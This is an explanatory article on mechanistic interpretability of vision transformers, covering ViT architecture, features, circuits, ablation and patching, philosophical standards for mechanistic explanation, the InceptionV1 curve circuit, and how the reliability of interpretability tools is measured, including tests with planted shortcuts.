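# Mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers, and how its explanations are tested

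## What is inside a vision transformer, and what does it mean to reverse-engineer one?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers, and passes information between those vectors through a stack of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the internal parts and steps that turn such a network's input into its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of language models, compared this task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In a vision transformer, the "program" consists of millions or billions of numbers learned during training rather than written by a programmer.

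### One image, from pixels to class scores

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). It adapted the transformer, by then the standard design for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The Base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, is a convenient example.

The network takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 16-by-16 squares, giving 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A learned matrix maps these to a vector of 768 numbers, though the sizes match only by coincidence (the Large model uses vectors of 1,024). The network then adds a learned position vector, because nothing else in the patch records where it came from. The result is called a token. One more token, the class token, doesn't correspond to any patch.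 It starts from the same value for every image, and the network later uses it to classify the image. The first of the 12 layers therefore receives 197 vectors of 768 numbers each.

Every layer begins with attention. Twelve attention heads run in parallel, and each one computes three vectors of 64 numbers for every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The similarity between one token's query and another token's key sets the weight between them:

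$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The softmax function makes each token's weights positive and scales them to sum to one. For each token, the head then averages all 197 values using these weights, and a learned matrix turns the average back into 768 numbers. A feed-forward block (also called an MLP) follows attention. It processes each token separately, expanding its vector to 3,072 numbers, applying a non-linear function and shrinking it back to 768. The whole model has 86 million parameters.

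Information can therefore move between patches only through attention. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trained a very small ViT without its attention blocks, so that it processed each patch alone and averaged the results. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, it reached 69.2% accuracy, against 78.2% for the same model with attention. The gap is surprisingly small, but one network was trained with attention and the other without it. A network trained with attention could lose far more accuracy if someone removed it afterwards.

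Neither block overwrites a token's vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and this running sum is the residual stream. For the class token, let $x_0$ be the starting vector, $a_{\ell,h}$ the vector that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds, and $m_\ell$ the vector that the feed-forward block adds. Leaving aside constant bias terms, the class token after the last layer is

$$x_{12} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\right)$$

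which is a sum of 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 vectors. The usual code hides this, because it joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as giving each head its own matrix and adding the results.

To get class scores, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row $w_c$ for each class $c$:

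$$s_c = w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_{12}) + b_c$$

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this gives 1,000 scores, called logits, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, a researcher can split the "zebra" score into 157 contributions and see which heads and blocks raised it. However, the normalisation LN divides by the spread of the whole vector, so the size of each contribution depends on all the others. The split also counts only direct effects. A head in layer 3 might add almost nothing to the zebra score itself but still supply the input that a head in layer 9 depends on.

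### Supervised models, CLIP and DINO

All ViTs use nearly the same formulas, but what the numbers encode depends on training. Interpretability researchers mostly study three kinds of training.

Supervised ViTs learn from labelled images through training that adjusts their weights to raise the score of the correct class. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used up to 303 million labelled images, and their best model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. Supervised ViTs have since grown as large as ViT-22B, which *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes as the culmination of that scaling effort.

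CLIP, from OpenAI, learns from images and their captions. An image encoder, often a ViT, and a text encoder each produce a vector, and training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. To classify an image, the user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra" for each candidate class and takes the dot product of each text vector with the image vector, so the text vectors serve as the rows $w_c$. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. Newer models of this type include MetaCLIP 2, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) tests the last two as image encoders. The boundaries of the family have become less clear, because some models combine captions with self-supervised training. *TIPSv2* (2026), which introduces one of the most recent image-text encoders, lists SigLIP 2 among them.

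The DINO family learns from images without labels or captions. Its name stands for self-distillation with no labels, as *DINO-QPM* (2026) explains. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Meta released the current version, DINOv3, in August 2025. Its largest model has 6.7 billion parameters, against 1.1 billion for DINOv2, and Siméoni and colleagues distilled it into Small, Base and Large versions. Researchers are still working out how DINOv3 differs from its predecessors, and *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (November 2026) compares all three generations. A DINO model doesn't produce class scores, so someone has to train a linear classifier on top of it. Any explanation of why DINO classified an image as a zebra is therefore partly an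 explanation of that classifier.

Interpretability work lags behind these releases. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit, supplies trained analysis tools for Base-sized CLIP and DINO models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses a supervised ViT-B and an OpenCLIP model of the same size. So much of the evidence comes from models with around a hundred million parameters, and it may or may not carry over to one with 6.7 billion.

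### Features, circuits and interventions

The field's vocabulary is older than the ViT. In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues) set out a programme for reverse-engineering InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the image. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. The programme's best-known product is the curve circuit, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues read off InceptionV1's weights and rebuilt as an artificial network in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Elhage and colleagues then applied the approach to language transformers, and most of the methods that researchers now use on ViTs came from research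 on language transformers.

A **feature** is an internal variable that responds to some property of the image. Olah and colleagues defined it as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If $d$ is that direction and $x$ is a token's vector, then $d \cdot x$ measures, roughly, how strongly the feature is present. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a feature partway through the network that is active on the foreheads of many different animals. A single neuron is the simplest direction, but often a poor feature. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which makes it polysemantic. The forehead feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

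A **circuit** is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is supposed to produce some behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, the connections from wheel and window detectors to a car detector form a circuit. Żukowska and colleagues use the word more coarsely: their parts are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and their circuit for a class is the set of connections between these parts that is sufficient to recognise it. The car circuit shows what each part detects and how the parts combine, whereas a list of connections between heads shows where information flows but not what happens to it along the way.

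**Ablation** means removing a part's contribution, or replacing it with a neutral value, to see what changes. In the residual replacement study, the neutral value is a feature's median activation over the dataset. Suppose the forehead feature is set to its median while the network processes a photograph of a cat. If the "tabby cat" score drops, the feature was contributing to it. Setting the feature to zero would be simpler, but the later layers may rarely receive that value, so the score could drop just because the input is unusual.

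**Activation patching** replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. Żukowska and colleagues pair a photograph of, say, a zebra with a copy in which software has replaced the animal with plausible background. Suppose the zebra score is 12 on the original and 2 on the copy. A researcher reruns the model on the copy but inserts one head's output from the original. If the score rises to 7, that head's output is enough to restore half of the difference. The result depends heavily on the choice of the second image. If a head adds the same vector for both images, patching it will have no effect, even if deleting it would make the model fail.

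Patching can also test a whole circuit. Żukowska and colleagues keep the activations from the original photograph in the connections inside a candidate circuit and replace those in all other connections with activations from the edited copy. They call the circuit faithful if the model's performance stays within a chosen margin of the full network's.

A mechanistic explanation differs from the more familiar heat map, which scores each region of an image by its supposed importance to the output. A heat map for the zebra might highlight the animal's flank, but the map alone cannot show whether the network detects stripes or the outline of a horse-like body. A mechanistic account has to identify the parts of the network that respond to the flank and trace how later layers use their output. Usage is not settled, however. Murphy separates such attribution methods from work on internal representations,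 whereas *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) counts attribution for CLIP as one branch of the mechanistic interpretability of ViTs, a field it describes as "still emerging".

### Why vision transformers are harder

In some respects a ViT is easier to take apart than InceptionV1. Its residual stream is a plain sum, and it moves information between patches and processes it in separate steps, whereas a convolution does both at once. But in InceptionV1 the connection between two neurons is a fixed grid of weights, 5 by 5 for the curve detectors, and a researcher can print it and see a curve. A ViT has no such fixed grid between patches, because it computes its attention weights anew for every image. With 197 tokens, each head has 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights, which makes about 5.6 million across the 144 heads of a ViT-B/16.

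Researchers who trace circuits in language models usually keep such numbers down by using short prompts, but this isn't possible with images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead averages each feature's activation over all tokens, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster and reduces it to a few seconds per image. However, the resulting circuit no longer shows where in the image each feature was active.

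Attention also mixes the tokens, even in the lowest layers, where Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads that spread their weights over most of the image. After a few layers, the vector at a patch's position may no longer mainly describe that patch. According to work summarised in *DINO-QPM*, some ViTs store information about the whole image in tokens from uninformative areas. DINOv3 has four extra "register" tokens to store this information instead. Mixing may also cause problems for tools that assume each token still describes its own patch. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) reports that MaskCLIP, a method for drawing heat maps, gave uninterpretable output on a 32-layer MetaCLIP 2 model. The paper's proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that so many layers had thoroughly mixed the patches' contents.

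Finally, a ViT has no fixed vocabulary like a language model's, as Joseph and colleagues note. With a language model, a researcher can swap one name in a sentence for another and leave the rest untouched, but a zebra in an image may cover dozens of patches, with no single patch that stands for it. Patching experiments therefore cut out and repaint parts of the image, and any trace the repainting leaves becomes part of the difference under study. The patch grid itself can also affect what the network learns. The residual replacement study describes a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that responds when a corner fits inside one patch but fails when the same corner falls across several.

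## When does an account of an image classifier explain it, and not just describe it?

An explanation of an image classifier shows what produces its behaviour, while a description only records that behaviour. A statement about the network's internals can still be a description. For example, "this direction in layer 6 has high values on zebras" describes the network, just as "this network recognises most zebras" does. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, distinguish re-describing a phenomenon in other terms from explaining it by identifying the causal structure behind it.

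Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, illustrate the difference with CLIP. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify a photograph of it as a phone. A heat map that highlights the label shows which part of the image led to the error, but not why the model relied on the writing rather than the apple. Researchers found neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding at least partly explains the mistake and predicts that other labels on other objects will cause similar ones.

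### Parts, activities and organisation

The standard these philosophers apply comes from work on biology and neuroscience. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave it an influential form in 2000. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies their view to explainable AI (XAI). On this view, a mechanism consists of entities, which are parts with properties such as structure and location, and activities, which are the changes these parts bring about. How the parts fit together determines what they produce between a set-up condition and a termination condition. In a ViT, the set-up condition is an image cut into tokens, and the termination condition is a list of class scores. Features and attention heads are candidate entities, and moving information from one token to another is an activity.

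In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver applied this view to models in neuroscience. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. Suppose a formula predicts a classifier's zebra score from the striped area of the image and the amount of grass in it. However accurate the formula is, it only describes the classifier until someone finds where the network computes those two quantities and how they affect the score.

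James Woodward's theory of causation gives a test for such claims. As Millière and Buckner present it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. Biologists can rarely hold everything else fixed, but a researcher can change one activation in a neural network and leave the rest unchanged. Ablation and activation patching are interventions of this kind.

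Kästner and Crook turn the standard into a research strategy with three activities. Decomposition breaks a capacity into smaller functions. For example, recognising a zebra might involve finding stripes, finding a horse-like outline and combining the two. Localisation assigns each function to a part of the network. Recomposition rebuilds the capacity from the parts to check that the account works. They contrast this strategy with the usual practice in explainable AI, where researchers pick a separate method for each context and end up with many unconnected facts.

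Rabiza adopts the same three activities. Stricter mechanists object that an explanation must fully describe every causally relevant part, whereas a neural network is an abstract specification that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits the physical details. Omitting the hardware seems reasonable, since the choice of chip makes almost no difference to a zebra score. But researchers could also use the term to excuse gaps in their account of the network's own computation, and those gaps matter much more.

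### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the software around it. With CLIP, the surrounding system includes the captions the user supplies as candidate classes. Wording those captions more carefully makes the mistake with the labelled apple much less common, so an account of the image encoder alone can't fully explain the mistake.

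An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, such as activations and weights, rather than to convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output without unexplained gaps. This rules out bare correlations, general laws ("larger models recognise more animals") and appeals to purpose ("this head is there to find animals"). An account is falsifiable, in the usual sense, if some possible result would count against it. "This head helps with recognition" is hard to falsify because it excludes very few results, whereas a short experiment could disprove "setting this feature to its median lowers the zebra score but not the horse score".

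These conditions determine what kind of explanation an account is, but a false account could meet all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a measure of how well an account fits the network, which they call explanatory faithfulness. Treat the explanation as an algorithm that produces an intermediate state $s_i$ at each layer $i$, and let $x_i$ be the network's actual activations. The explanation is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that

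$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the final outputs agree. Żukowska and colleagues used a behavioural criterion for their circuits, requiring performance within a chosen margin of the full network's.

The stronger criterion is hard to apply because an account in terms of "stripes" and "outline" has two variables, whereas each layer of a ViT-B/16 outputs 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers. Someone has to decide which of those numbers correspond to which variable, and how closely they must match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the required precision, and even how to measure it, depends on what the explanation is for. A safety guarantee needs a closer fit than a rough steering method.

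### An invented stripe feature, step by step

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, break the path from observation to mechanism into smaller inferences. They drew their principles from the history of neuroscience, and they intend researchers to revisit them as evidence comes in rather than work through them in a fixed order. An invented example shows what each would require. Suppose that the highest values of $d \cdot x$, for a direction $d$ in the sixth layer of a ViT-B/16, occur almost exclusively on photographs of zebras, and a researcher names the direction "zebra stripes".

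Using this name assumes that a direction is the right thing to study, which Hu and colleagues treat as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists excluded the neurons that individually responded to information about a task and could still read that information from the remaining neurons together. The researcher could similarly remove $d$ from the activations and try to detect stripes in what remains. If this works just as well, $d$ is only one of several carriers of the information.

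**Is the information present?** Photographs of zebras also contain savannah, manes and four legs. To isolate stripes, the researcher needs images of striped shirts and pedestrian crossings, plain horses on savannah, and zebras so far away that their stripes blur into grey. If $d \cdot x$ tracks the stripes across all of these, the network contains information about stripes, but this doesn't show whether later layers use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Hu and colleagues cite a real example from human vision, a study in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

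**Does the network use it?** The researcher now sets $d \cdot x$ to its median value in every token and runs the network on several hundred zebra photographs. If the average zebra score falls from 12 to 9, while the same change along random directions barely affects it, then the later layers depend on this direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, also require the reverse test, because something that represents a property must be able to misrepresent it. If the researcher patches the stripe activation into the network as it processes a photograph of a plain horse, the network should become more likely to classify the horse as a zebra.

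A feature that passes both tests is a cause of the zebra score, but the size of its effect is hard to interpret. When researchers ablate attention heads in language models, later parts of the network partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The three-point drop may therefore understate what the feature normally contributes. It could also overstate the contribution if the ablation disturbs later parts of the network. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song, apparently because the sudden loss also disturbs downstream regions, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

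At least two accounts of what the stripe feature does fit the results so far. The feature might supply evidence for the class "zebra", which later layers convert into a higher score. Or it might help separate the animal from the background, so that later attention heads gather information from the right patches. Ablating the feature lowers the zebra score in both cases, which is why Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to test something for which their predictions differ. If the feature separates animal from background, removing it should shift later attention away from the animal's patches and also lower the scores of other patterned animals. If it only supplies evidence for "zebra", attention should stay roughly where it was. Neither result would show what produces the stripe feature or what the network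 combines it with.

**How do the parts fit together?** Suppose the researcher has also found a feature for horse-like outlines, and that removing it alone lowers the zebra score from 12 to 8. The informative experiment is to remove both:

| Zebra score without either feature | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 5 | The two features contribute independently, since the drops of 3 and 4 add up to 7 |
| 8 | Stripes make no difference once the outline is gone, so they work through it or only alongside it |
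| 1 | Each feature was partly making up for the loss of the other |

Neuroscientists used the same logic on mice that were preparing a movement. When they briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to its previous pattern, but when they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover by the end of the waiting period. This suggested that each side can maintain the plan and restore the other. A full account of the zebra example would also have to trace the stripe feature back through the earlier layers to the pixels.

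**Does the account hold elsewhere?** The researcher would repeat the work on drawings, on a network trained from a different random start, and on CLIP and DINO models. The direction $d$ will not reappear in another network, because each network arranges its activations differently, but the rule "stripes plus outline gives zebra" might. Hu and colleagues point to language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, although the components implementing it changed. If only the rule recurs, the explanation should be about the rule, and the researcher has to reconsider the choice of a single direction. Even then, a rival mechanism might produce the same results, and the account would not cover the other 999 ImageNet classes.

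All these results also depend on how the researcher measured them, since a different neutral value, image set or score could change the answer at any stage. Hu and colleagues' principles help identify missing evidence, but they don't specify how large a drop or how many networks would be enough.

### The curve circuit and its hand-written copy

The strongest test case in vision is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. The neurons are in a fairly early layer called mixed3b, and each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what excites them. Images optimised to excite one of the neurons contain curves, as do the ImageNet photographs that excite it most. Artificial curves also excite it, but straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.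 As a photograph rotates, one neuron's response fades while that of the next neuron in the family grows. The other three arguments concern connections. The incoming weights form a recognisable algorithm, later neurons use the output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals, and a hand-written copy of the neurons behaves much like the original.

Kästner and Crook point out that neurons tuned to a limited set of curved objects could have produced the same responses to photographs. That explanation is unlikely, because the neurons also responded to simple synthetic curves, whatever their fill and colour.

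Cammarata and colleagues then traced the curve neurons' inputs back towards the pixels. Filters for edges and fine gratings feed into rough line detectors. These combine into proper line detectors and early curve detectors, which combine into the full curve detectors. The curve visible in the printed weights appears at this last step, between an early curve detector and a full one of the same orientation. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but the same pattern repeats at each orientation, so a few sentences can describe most of it.

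To test this account, the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand, working from their understanding of the algorithm instead of copying InceptionV1's weights. A small program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons. When they showed both networks the same synthetic curves, the hand-set neurons responded in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described the ability to write weights by hand as "a very high standard" for understanding a system.

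Kästner and Crook call the copy a severe test, in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense of a test that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. Whether the test is severe depends on the hypothesis. The copy is convincing evidence that building curves from lines, in the way the researchers described, is enough to produce responses like InceptionV1's. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 works this way, because an engineer who had never seen the network could also write a curve detector, and its responses might look similar. The evidence that InceptionV1 works this way comes mainly from the weights the researchers read. The copy adds a check that they hadn't overlooked an essential part of the mechanism.

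The hand-written detectors left out some less essential parts of the originals and were less robust to colour and texture. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that InceptionV1's curve detectors have many small incoming weights whose role they didn't understand, and that the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves. Similar responses to isolated curves don't establish that InceptionV1 would classify photographs equally well with the hand-written detectors in place of its own. The account also ends at curves, so it doesn't explain any class score.

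Olah and colleagues had written that the curve neurons together cover the full range of orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) later trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers and tested the resulting features on synthetic curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, but others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered. Gorton also examined a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split this neuron mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder favour sparser solutions. Gorton presents these as examples from an early report, not as a systematic survey. They still show a limit of the hand-written test, because a copy can match the chosen neurons perfectly without revealing that the network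 also represents curves in combinations of neurons.

Curves are also a favourable subject. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) presents curve detectors as a modest step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted, and artificial curves are simple to generate. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a similar progression from lines to curves in a ViT, so part of the account may carry over. But a stripe detector for a ViT would be harder to write by hand. It would need rules for how attention computes new weights for each image, and there is no simple way to generate images of every kind of zebra.

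### Other views of what an explanation needs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation has to compress what it explains in a way that gives people understanding. Without this requirement, the weights might seem to explain everything, since they are exact and anyone who has them can compute the result of any intervention. A full list of the network's operations arguably even meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions, because it concerns the model, refers to real quantities, leaves no causal gaps and would produce detectable errors if it were wrong. But Millière and Buckner argue that a complete mathematical description of a network, as one enormous composite function, would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context. A reader can use a few sentences about lines and curves to work out what to expect from a curve at a new orientation, but would have to run the calculation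 if given only the 50,000 parameters.

The objection is right that the weights leave out nothing causal. The disagreement is over whether an explanation must also be intelligible to someone, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability assume that it must. They therefore rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, the assumption that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that this assumption is true, and if it is false, the most accurate account of some classifiers may be one that nobody can use.

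A second view holds that an idealised account can explain a network without mapping onto all, or even any, of its parts. Physicists, for example, learn a great deal from models of pendulums without friction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such explanations epistemic, not ontic, and accept that they can give useful rules of thumb, but don't count them as mechanistic interpretability. The boundary is less clear in practice, because the curve account and the residual replacement study both idealise. The first ignores many small weights, and the second averages each feature over all the tokens.

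The kind of idealisation matters. If an account leaves out small weights, researchers can restore them and measure how much difference they make. The formula that predicts zebra scores from striped area and grass differs because its variables may correspond to nothing in the network. It could still help a wildlife survey decide which photographs a person should check. But it doesn't show researchers where to intervene, and there is little reason to trust it on images unlike those used to fit it.

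Others want an explanation to include the network's history. A complete account of the stripe feature wouldn't explain why training produced a network that relies on stripes, when body shape might have served as well. The reason might be in the training images. If almost every striped animal with hooves in them is a zebra, stripes are an easy and reliable cue. With such an explanation, researchers could make predictions that they couldn't make from the mechanism alone, such as what would happen if they added thousands of pictures of okapis, which have striped legs, and retrained the network.

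Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. The basic rule is already known. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the network's error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Knowing this rule no more explains why a stripe feature formed than knowing the weights explains what it does. Simon and colleagues therefore look for simplified cases that they can solve exactly, and for laws that hold across many networks. They see this work as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology, with each supporting the other. So far, though, the theory mostly describes broad averages over the whole network, such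 as how error falls as models grow, and it is a long way from predicting an individual feature. A mechanistic account can show how stripes raise a zebra score without any theory of training, just as a physiologist can explain how a heart pumps without knowing how hearts evolved.

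## What makes an interpretability tool reliable?

Heat maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding programs are measuring instruments for neural networks. Each takes a network, and usually some images, and produces output such as a picture, a list of features or a set of connections. Anyone can check a thermometer in melting ice, which is always at 0 °C, but researchers can't check these tools on a trained vision transformer in the same way, because nobody knows in advance which mechanism it uses. They therefore check whether a tool has the general properties of a good instrument, and also test it on networks into which they have built a mechanism themselves.

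### The properties of a good instrument

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that draws mostly on language models, give formulas for measuring most of the properties that matter:

| Property | Question | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the reading match what the network computes? | Compare the importance a tool assigns to a part with the effect of ablating it |
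| Stability | Does the reading survive a rerun or a trivial change? | Repeat with new random seeds, other settings or slightly altered images |
| Specificity | Does the tool respond only to its target? | Check unrelated behaviours and count false alarms |
| Comprehensibility | Do people understand the reading, and in the same way? | Ask several people to interpret it, or to predict what the network will do |
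| Usefulness | Does the tool help someone do a job? | Compare how many errors people fix with and without it |

In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged researchers to separate an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A heat map that covers a zebra's body is plausible, but it's unfaithful if the network relied on the grass. Researchers often score heat maps by their overlap with a box drawn around the animal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that this score mixes the two properties, so a faithful map can score poorly when the network relied on the background.

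To measure faithfulness, let $M$ be the score of interest, such as the zebra score. Ablating a part $S$ on image $x$ lowers that score by

$$s(S,x) = M(x) - M(x;\, S \leftarrow \text{neutral})$$

The tool's own importance score, $a(S,x)$, should rise and fall with $s(S,x)$. Suppose a tool predicts that ablating one head will lower the zebra score by 2, 4 and 6 points on three photographs, and the actual drops are 1, 2 and 3. The predictions correlate perfectly with the actual drops but are twice as large. Barez and colleagues therefore also calculate the average error, which is 2 points here. Different measures of faithfulness can also conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

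Stability is easier to measure, but it is weaker evidence of reliability. A program that highlights the edges in a photograph without using the network is perfectly stable, yet it doesn't explain what the network does. Instability is a clear warning, however. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks on gradient-based heat maps in which an almost invisible change to an image leaves the prediction nearly the same but changes the map substantially.

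Barez and colleagues define the specificity of a part of a network as its effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a stripe feature lowers the zebra score by 3 points, the tiger score by 1 and two other scores by half a point each, its specificity is 3/5, or 0.6. Adding more controls that the feature affects lowers this number, so it is hard to interpret without the list of controls. For a tool that flags faulty models, specificity instead means the share of sound models that it leaves unflagged.

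Testing whether a tool is comprehensible and useful requires people. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations into three levels. Functionally grounded evaluations use no people, human-grounded ones give lay people a simplified task, and application-grounded ones have experts use the tool in their real work. For a zebra classifier, the three levels might involve calculating the correlation above, asking volunteers to guess which photographs the network will get wrong, and counting the errors that wildlife survey staff catch. According to Sarpong and Commey, most evaluations of attribution methods are functionally grounded, and application-grounded ones remain rare, although they are often the most relevant to decisions.

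### Recent standards for reporting

In a July 2026 paper, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. They ask researchers to state which output they are explaining, what counts as an input feature, which reference image they compare against, how they approximated the result and which known failures might apply. Such details can reverse a result. For example, Integrated Gradients adds up a score's sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the real one, and changing the reference from black to the average image can flip the sign of most pixels' importance. Sarpong and Commey also ask for a sanity check, such as randomising the network's weights, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability.

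The checklist explicitly excludes mechanistic interpretability, whose methods don't score input features, but much of it would transfer easily. Researchers who use ablation could report their neutral value, just as those who use attribution report their reference image. Barez and colleagues' protocol covers mechanistic methods directly. They ask researchers to compare their results with simple baselines, including random directions and single neurons, and to report failures as well as successes.

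Lee, Liu and colleagues set a more demanding standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper from May 2026. They argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable and reproducible, and must predict how a model will behave on new kinds of input. They grade four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the features they find depend on the data used to train them, and attention maps fail on all three. These grades are judgements of whole families and rest mainly on language models, so they are a reason to test a vision tool but can't replace the test.

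### What a warning is worth

Suppose a tool flags 90% of the models that rely on a shortcut and 30% of those that don't, and that one model in ten has a shortcut. Among 1,000 models, 100 have one, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 270 of the 900 sound models. Of its 360 flags, only 90 are right:

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

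The tool is more reliable when it doesn't flag a model than when it does. Only 10 of the 640 unflagged models, or 1.6%, have a shortcut. Detecting every shortcut would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 25% to 27%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 30% to 5% would raise it to 67%. A second tool with the same error rates would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first tool's, because half of the models that both tools flagged would have a shortcut. But two tools that both use the network's gradients probably make many of the same mistakes.

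A tool's measured accuracy therefore depends on how many of the benchmark's models contain shortcuts. If researchers planted shortcuts in half of their test models, 75% of this tool's flags would be right, compared with 25% when a hospital used it on ordinary models.

### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagined an engineer who receives an X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital's tag in the images. To find out whether standard tools would reveal the problem, they trained convolutional networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, every image of one class had a text tag. In others, every image of one class had a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

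The researchers first confirmed that each network had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to images the network had placed in other classes and counting how many moved to the class linked with the cue. A network counted as having the shortcut only if more than 85% moved. In a normal network, fewer than 10% moved for any of the cues.

Four kinds of heat map highlighted the tag when it was present, but they also highlighted it in normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar each map was to an ideal one that marks only the tag, using an index on which identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0. On the dog photographs, raw gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that used the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. The other three methods scored higher for networks that used the tag, but by 0.07 at most. The gaps were wider on the hand X-rays, between 0.09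 and 0.21.

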